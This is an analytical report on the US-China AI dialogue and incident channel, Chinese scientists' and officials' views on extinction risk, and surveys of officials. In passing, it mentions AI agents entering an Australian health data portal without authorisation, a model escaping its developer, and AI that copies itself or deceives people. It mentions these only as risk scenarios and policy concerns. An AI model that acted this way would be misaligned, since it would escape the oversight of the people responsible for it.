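At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Xi and Trump's governments agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). In September, during Xi's visit to Washington, they agreed on a standing dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026).

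| | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | China-US AI Dialogue | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue |
| First session | September 2026, during trade talks | Due in November 2026 |
| Result of the September summit | Talks on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | Much the same |
| AI at the November summit | AI should always remain under human control | People should take part in military decisions; some minimal limits are good |

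*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) uses the American name for the talks. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, so the name does not mean that the talks are specifically about machines far more intelligent than people. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. But in the official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump says 超级智能 ("super intelligence") while Xi still says 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence").

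China and the United States also disagree about whether the dialogue has begun. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the first session had taken place, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* adds that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it as part of the eighth round of trade talks in New York. The US administration described the November session as the first, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Officials of the two governments had met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, so neither session was strictly the first.

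Beijing's decision to run the dialogue through the trade talks has advantages. He Lifeng is senior enough to make commitments, and he and Bessent already meet regularly. But trade negotiators are used to exchanging concessions and might treat safety as one. Three days before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask for some of those chips in return for information about a dangerous model, and an American negotiator would probably refuse.

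The arrangement also makes it harder for outsiders to follow the China-US AI dialogue. On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokeswoman Mao Ning told the reporter to ask the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*.

Bessent was more forthcoming, saying on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had earlier suggested that future sessions could cover what to do about AI agents that nobody can control.

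UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on a Taiwanese news site, gives 27 November as the date of the next session. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri published three days before that date, refers to the session as forthcoming, and it is unclear whether it took place. Abiri proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would go further than Bessent's exchange of methods, because governments can compare tests without requiring companies to pass them.

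The dialogue narrowly qualifies as acting on the estimate because it is a new institution and Xi, in Shenzhen, presented closer communication as a way to keep AI under human control. The connection is weak, though, because Xinhua's announcement of the dialogue in September mentioned only unspecified "risks and benefits".

### The incident channel

The incident channel would be useful even if AI had no chance of causing extinction. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure on their own. He writes that it is unclear how either government would convince the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. OpenAI's agents had already entered an Australian government health data portal. If the portal had been Chinese, Beijing might well have suspected American spies.

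An accident could then lead to retaliation between two nuclear powers. A government could worry about that without expecting superintelligence, so the channel is weak evidence of what either government believes about extinction.

The usefulness of the planned US-China AI incident channel will depend mostly on what counts as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, two American analysts suggest different thresholds. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, a consultancy, thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

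Under Chan's threshold, neither government would have to tell the other about a model that escaped from its developer but harmed nobody, though this warning would matter most to anyone worried about loss of control. Triolo's threshold would cover many such cases, but it might also produce so many notifications that officials stopped reading them carefully.

Triolo also notes that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, since Beijing can't warn Washington about an accident that a Chinese company hasn't reported. Each government would also have to trust the other with embarrassing information. Former US officials told Chow that safety talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument could persuade sceptical Americans to support the talks, but it also gives Chinese officials a good reason to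 say as little as possible in them.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### Scientists and state advisers

Several Chinese scientists have warned about extinction more plainly than their government. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the Center for AI Safety's statement in 2023. So did Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the technology company Baidu who runs an AI institute at Tsinghua University.

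That July, Zeng told the UN Security Council that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the near and long term. He did not consider existing systems truly intelligent. In the near term, he worried that AI would exploit human weaknesses, and in the long term, that nobody had given a superintelligence any reason to protect people. He did not estimate the probability of either risk.

Zeng was giving his own view, but he was not fully independent, because the academy is a state institution and he has served on a government committee on AI governance. He kept his career after warning about extinction at the United Nations, so officials evidently did not regard the subject as taboo.

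Chinese and Western scientists have also issued joint statements through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in Britain in October 2023. The Chinese participants included Zhang and Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The scientists at the first meeting called on leading AI companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and on governments to fund independent safety research in at least the same proportion. For comparison, the British AI Security Institute's £240 million is 12 percent of the funding in the AI plan it comes from.

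In Beijing in March 2024, the group proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without explicit human approval. At later meetings in Venice and Shanghai, the participants again warned about losing control of advanced AI. They based their case on how bad the outcome would be and, like the Center for AI Safety, gave no probability.

The organisers invited people who already took the danger seriously, so the statements cannot show what most Chinese researchers think. The signatures of state advisers are more informative. Xue Lan, who chairs the government's expert committee on AI governance, signed the red lines statement, as did Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Fu is unlikely to have signed such a text alongside foreigners in Beijing if she expected the government to object, which suggests that the government tolerated the statement but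 not that it agreed.

Other advisers want China to move faster. Zhu Songchun, a member of China's national political advisory body, runs a state-backed institute in Beijing that aims to build artificial general intelligence. He has compared the goal's importance to that of the programme that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. The comparison does not show how dangerous he thinks success would be, since the scientists who built the bomb did not consider it safe.

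There is little survey data on Chinese researchers. The 352 respondents to the 2016 AI Impacts survey were asked when machines would outperform people at every task. The median answer was 28 years among those who took their first degree in China and 76 years among those who studied in the United States. Many of the first group may have been working abroad by then, and the question did not cover risk. No published survey seems to have collected extinction probabilities from a large sample of researchers in China, so it is unknown whether Zeng is typical of his colleagues.

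### Doubts about the warnings

Zhou Hongyi, who founded the Chinese internet security company Qihoo 360, responded to the Western open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause in AI development by saying that the greatest danger was failing to develop AI at all. This is a serious argument for a country that is behind, because stopping is also risky if a rival might use powerful AI against it. Trump made nearly the same argument about China, so each country's fear of falling behind gives the other a reason to keep going.

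Some Chinese critics think that Western talk of catastrophe is an excuse for holding China back, and statements by American officials could easily reinforce that view. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks, was for US laboratories to keep their lead. He defended the restrictions on chips in the same interview.

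The suspicion is a poor argument against the estimates, even if it is right about some American motives, because a government can exploit a real danger as easily as an invented one. It also doesn't explain why Zeng, Zhang and Yao, who had nothing to gain from restrictions on Chinese technology, joined in the warnings.

### Belief, diplomacy or control at home

Analysts disagree about whether the official statements reflect real concern. Brian Tse, founder of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes international cooperation on AI safety, argued in TIME in August 2025 that China takes the issue seriously. He pointed out that Chinese regulators require safety assessments before companies launch generative AI services and had recently removed more than 3,500 AI products from the market.

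Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, was more cautious. In an analysis published in August 2024, he found that AI safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but remained tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress. He also noted that *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", which makes it hard to tell whether an official document is about losing control of AI or about public unrest.

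Xi's calls for human control are easy to explain as diplomacy, because he gives up nothing by making them and they make China look responsible. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for global AI governance and said in the same answer that the United Nations should have a central role in a fairer system. China would have more influence in such a system than in one that American companies and their government designed.

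Diplomacy probably isn't the whole explanation. A country that trails in advanced chips would gain most from a pause, or at least from binding limits on the leading country, but in the official account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi asked only for communication and coordination. He may, however, have known that Trump would refuse anything stronger.

China's rules fit the domestic-control explanation better than Xi's remarks do. Under regulations in force since August 2023, generative AI services must uphold "core socialist values", and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks for companies to test for. The first group covers content that violates those values, and the others mainly cover issues such as discrimination and privacy. The list does not include a model escaping its operators' control. The standard does advise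 companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people or copy itself, but it includes no test for either.

Tse's examples of assessments and removals show that Chinese regulators can check models before release and take products off the market, which British ministers still can't do. But officials mostly used those powers against forbidden content, fraud and unregistered services. The powers could also help prevent loss of control, but someone would still have to persuade officials to use them for that purpose.

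The 2023 regulations also do not cover systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so a hack in China like the Hugging Face one could begin with such a system.

The three explanations can all be true. Xi may worry about losing control of AI, see a diplomatic advantage in saying so, and run a state whose regulators care most about what chatbots say about the party. In 2023, only the last of these concerns had rules backed by officials and penalties, but that does not mean the others were insincere.

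China's closest equivalent to AISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that existing universities and research institutes launched at the time of the Paris summit in February 2025. Researchers at Carnegie concluded that its main role, at least at first, was to represent China abroad. The association has no laboratory of its own, but it can still be useful if its members do the testing. However, foreign governments cannot ask it for official test results on Chinese models the way they might ask AISI for results on British ones.

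Spending would be better evidence of concern, but China does not appear to publish a total for AI safety. In January 2025, state investors set up a fund of about 60 billion yuan (a little over $8 billion) for the AI industry. Without a comparable safety figure, nobody can calculate a Chinese ratio of safety to promotion spending like Britain's 1 to 7. City governments, universities and state laboratories all pay for some safety research out of broader budgets, and their total safety spending could be larger than AISI's or much smaller.

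## Polls and interviews that ask officials directly

Officials can say things in an anonymous survey that they would leave out of a speech or a bill. But none of the surveys described here asked them for the probability that AI causes human extinction. The closest was a 2026 survey of 111 people in American national security, most of them current or former officials, which asked about a catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people. The evidence is weaker for 2023 to 2025, when the 5 percent survey median was new, and consists of surveys about other aspects of AI and accounts from campaigners who met politicians.

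### Local officials and members of parliament

The most careful survey covers officials with little power over frontier AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed random samples of elected officials from American counties, municipalities and townships, 524 in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. The question closest to extinction was whether AI would have a positive or negative effect on the United States until 2100. In 2022, 37 percent expected a positive effect and 35 percent a negative one, compared with 22 and 55 percent in 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 percent, and among Republicans from 43 to 68 percent.

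An official who expected a negative effect could have been thinking of lost jobs or of human extinction. When asked about specific effects between 2025 and 2050, 83 percent expected more surveillance, the most common answer. The second wave was under way when the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement, but Hatz and colleagues repeated their 2022 questions, so the results cannot show whether the statement affected officials' views. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT between the two waves is a likelier reason for the more negative answers.

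The survey also included a small experiment in which randomly chosen officials read, before the question about 2100, that children born in their community today might still be alive then. Their answers hardly differed from the other officials'. If officials neglected distant dangers only because 2100 felt remote, the reminder should have made some difference. This is weak evidence, because one sentence about children is a mild prompt and the question did not mention a catastrophe.

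More than half of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Most also thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker close to effective altruism, funded the survey, so a sceptic of AI Impacts' funding could raise the same objection here. But the survey never mentioned extinction, so it can hardly have pushed officials towards that concern.

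For Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), the polling company YouGov questioned 108 members of the House of Commons, about one in six, in May 2023. Forty-four percent felt optimistic about AI, and only 23 percent felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. The topics Appraise lists include jobs, fairness and disinformation, but not extinction. MPs who do not understand AI's implications have probably not studied the extinction estimates and rejected them, so the low figure fits inattention better than considered disbelief. However, MPs might report a similar lack of understanding of other subjects, such as pensions.

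Polls have asked congressional staff about AI legislation. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 11 percent thought a federal AI framework was likely to pass in the current Congress, compared with 48 percent for a farm bill. In an earlier edition, apparently from 2024, 13 percent expected AI regulation to pass that year, the same share as for a marijuana banking bill. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57 percent of aides in a separate survey wanted a mix of federal and state rules. These results don't show how many staff worry about extinction, because a staffer who thinks AI is harmless could give the same answers as one who fears extinction but doesn't expect Congress to act.

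### Percentages from 111 national security practitioners

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) did ask for probabilities. Of the 350 people invited, 111 completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The response rate of about 32 percent was roughly twice that of AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Of the respondents, 87 percent worked or had worked for the US government, and they included former under secretaries and retired generals.

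| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
| Chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2050 | 40% of respondents gave at least 5%; a quarter gave at least 10% |
| Is that chance at or above the level they would accept? | Yes for 61% of those who gave both figures |

These participants clearly did not treat the risk as zero, but their answers are a poor guide to opinion across the national security establishment. The researchers recruited them through professional networks and participants' suggestions, and 85 percent dealt with AI risks or opportunities at work. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that people who consider AI an important issue are probably overrepresented. The survey falls somewhere between academic work and a campaign poll because it had support from the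 Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development.

The Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that ran the survey, has made the loss-of-control result sound more alarming than it was. Its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), says that 33 percent of respondents "expected that scenario to occur", but 33 percent was the median probability respondents gave. In the institute's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, the lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, describes respondents as "very confident" that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, though their median answer was only one in three.

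The answers about catastrophe were much lower. Only 40 percent of respondents gave a probability of 5 percent or more, so the median was below 5 percent. Most respondents may still have agreed with AI researchers. Spread evenly, a 5 percent risk over a century comes to about 1.2 percent between 2026 and 2050, so someone who accepted the AI Impacts median could have given a low answer. The two surveys also asked about different events, since 10 million deaths is about one eight-hundredth of humanity, far short of extinction.

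The difference between the first two rows of the table suggests that most respondents did not expect a loss of control to kill 10 million people. Some may have imagined AI agents loose in computer networks. Others may have imagined people gradually handing decisions to machines, which 39 percent ranked among the top three threats from AI. Far more respondents, 72 percent, ranked misuse by adversaries in the top three.

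The 61 percent figure also does not show that a majority considered the danger too high. It includes people who put the risk exactly at the level they would accept, such as anyone who answered 1 percent to both questions. Many respondents also declined to name an acceptable level.

### What campaigners heard

People who brief politicians for a living have met far more of them than the researchers behind any of these surveys, but their aim was to persuade. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes García Martínez's work for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Between late 2024 and May 2025 she briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians, roughly a third each from the Commons, the Lords and the devolved legislatures. By the time of *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat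 from AI*, she had doubled the number of meetings.

By May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement on superintelligence, according to lgonza in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* The essay is by two members of a group that works with ControlAI, who disclose this conflict of interest. Of the politicians who had not supported the campaign before a meeting, about 48.5 percent signed.

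That percentage is weak evidence of what Parliament as a whole thinks, because the politicians had agreed to a meeting and heard one side of the argument before the people who briefed them asked them to sign. The statement is also easier to sign than a 5 percent estimate, since a politician who put the chance of extinction at one in a million could agree with all of it. Its one sentence on extinction says that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk a global priority, which is true whether or not they are right. The rest says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation.

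Some signatories also backed legislation. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a ControlAI supporter, drafted an amendment with the group's help that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI models in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it, including Sir Desmond Swayne, who had raised extinction in the human rights committee three months earlier. Sponsoring a specific legal power is better evidence of concern than signing a general statement, though the power would also be useful against cyberattacks.

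ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, thinks the main obstacle is ignorance. "Most lawmakers still have not heard about superintelligence and its dangers," he says in California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. Ministers heard much more from the industry than from its critics. lgonza counts 530 AI-related ministerial meetings with the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. But the count does not show what people discussed, and some company leaders had signed the extinction statement.

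Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a different account of Washington in *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, a page on the companion website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They quote an AI policy adviser they know, whose impression in June 2025 was that Congress generally did not believe the companies' claims to be working on superintelligence, with "some important exceptions". This is one unnamed person's view of several hundred legislators, reported by two authors who want to stop the technology.

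If the adviser was right, Congress doubted an earlier step in the argument than the one the surveys measure. A senator might agree that superintelligence would probably kill everyone and still not worry, because he thinks the companies' plans to build it are just marketing. His answer to a question about the overall chance of extinction would not show which step he doubted.

If Anyone Builds It also reports that Yudkowsky and Soares often meet policymakers who think the companies have AI under control, and people in the industry who expect regulation to solve the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares think politicians who talk of winning the race with China must be assuming that engineers will work out how to control AI, since otherwise nobody can win. But they concede that those politicians may be thinking of a race to build better chatbots, which wouldn't require that assumption.

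Miotti and the adviser both attribute inaction to politicians who never properly considered the danger. This explanation calls for caution because it means neither man has to say why someone might hear the argument and find it weak. A briefing organisation also has an interest in believing that more briefings are the remedy.

### Why officials might not have acted

Campaigners and officials have suggested at least four reasons for inaction on extinction risk. Officials may not believe the estimates, may believe them but know of no measure that would help, may think falling behind China would be worse, or may never have given the matter much attention. A survey could distinguish these reasons with fairly simple questions.

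| Explanation | Answer that would support it | Closest question in these surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelief | "The chance is practically zero." | Chance of 10 million deaths by 2050 |
| No known remedy | "The chance is several percent, but no law would lower it." | Effectiveness of measures against catastrophic AI risk |
| Competition with China | "I would support a strict law only if China adopted it too." | Risk they would accept to keep American leadership in AI |
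| Lack of attention | "I had not heard of these estimates." | Whether MPs feel they understand AI |

Three of the four closest questions come from the 2026 survey. Its respondents rated testing and evaluating models as the most effective way to reduce catastrophic risk, so they thought something could be done. But they also said that no institution had a mechanism for acting on a warning sign of lost control. This suggests a variant of the second explanation, in which officials know of a useful measure but lack the authority or staff to carry it out. This variant would fit many of the respondents especially well, because they are former officials and no longer have any authority.

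The question about acceptable risk comes closest to testing the effect of competition. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 8 percent and would accept 10 percent to keep the American lead is putting competition ahead of the danger. If the same person would accept only 1 percent, competition does not explain their inaction. The published total of 61 percent does not separate people whose risk estimate is far above their limit from those whose estimate equals it. It also omits everyone who would not name a limit, which might well include people who want to stay ahead of China whatever the risk.

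The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy provides written evidence of this reasoning. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote its statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The statement compares two risks without giving the size of either. "Imperfect alignment" could mean a machine that turns against humanity or one that misidentifies a truck, so the strategy does not show that the Pentagon had considered the risk of extinction and accepted it.

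Public statements are a poor substitute for a survey. *What Washington says about AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used one AI model to research what every member of Congress had said about AI, and another to score their concern about existential risk and competition with China. The method covers members who would never fill in a questionnaire, but the writer admits that the scores are subjective and noisy. Scores based on public remarks also can't show whether a member who has never mentioned extinction is unconvinced, unaware or afraid of ridicule.

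Researchers could learn more from an experiment that showed the AI Impacts median to a randomly chosen half of a group of officials, then asked all of them whether they would support compulsory licences for frontier models. If the officials who saw the estimate were much more supportive, lack of attention would explain part of the inaction. Asking again, supposing that China had adopted the same rule, would show how much competition mattered. Officials who still said no could explain whether they doubted the estimate or the licences.

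None of these surveys included such a test, although Hatz and colleagues randomly assigned their prompt about children. It would not take much time. The national security practitioners answered more than 70 questions for an honorarium of $150. Persuading serving ministers and members of Congress to take part would be harder, and some would probably hand the questionnaire to an aide.
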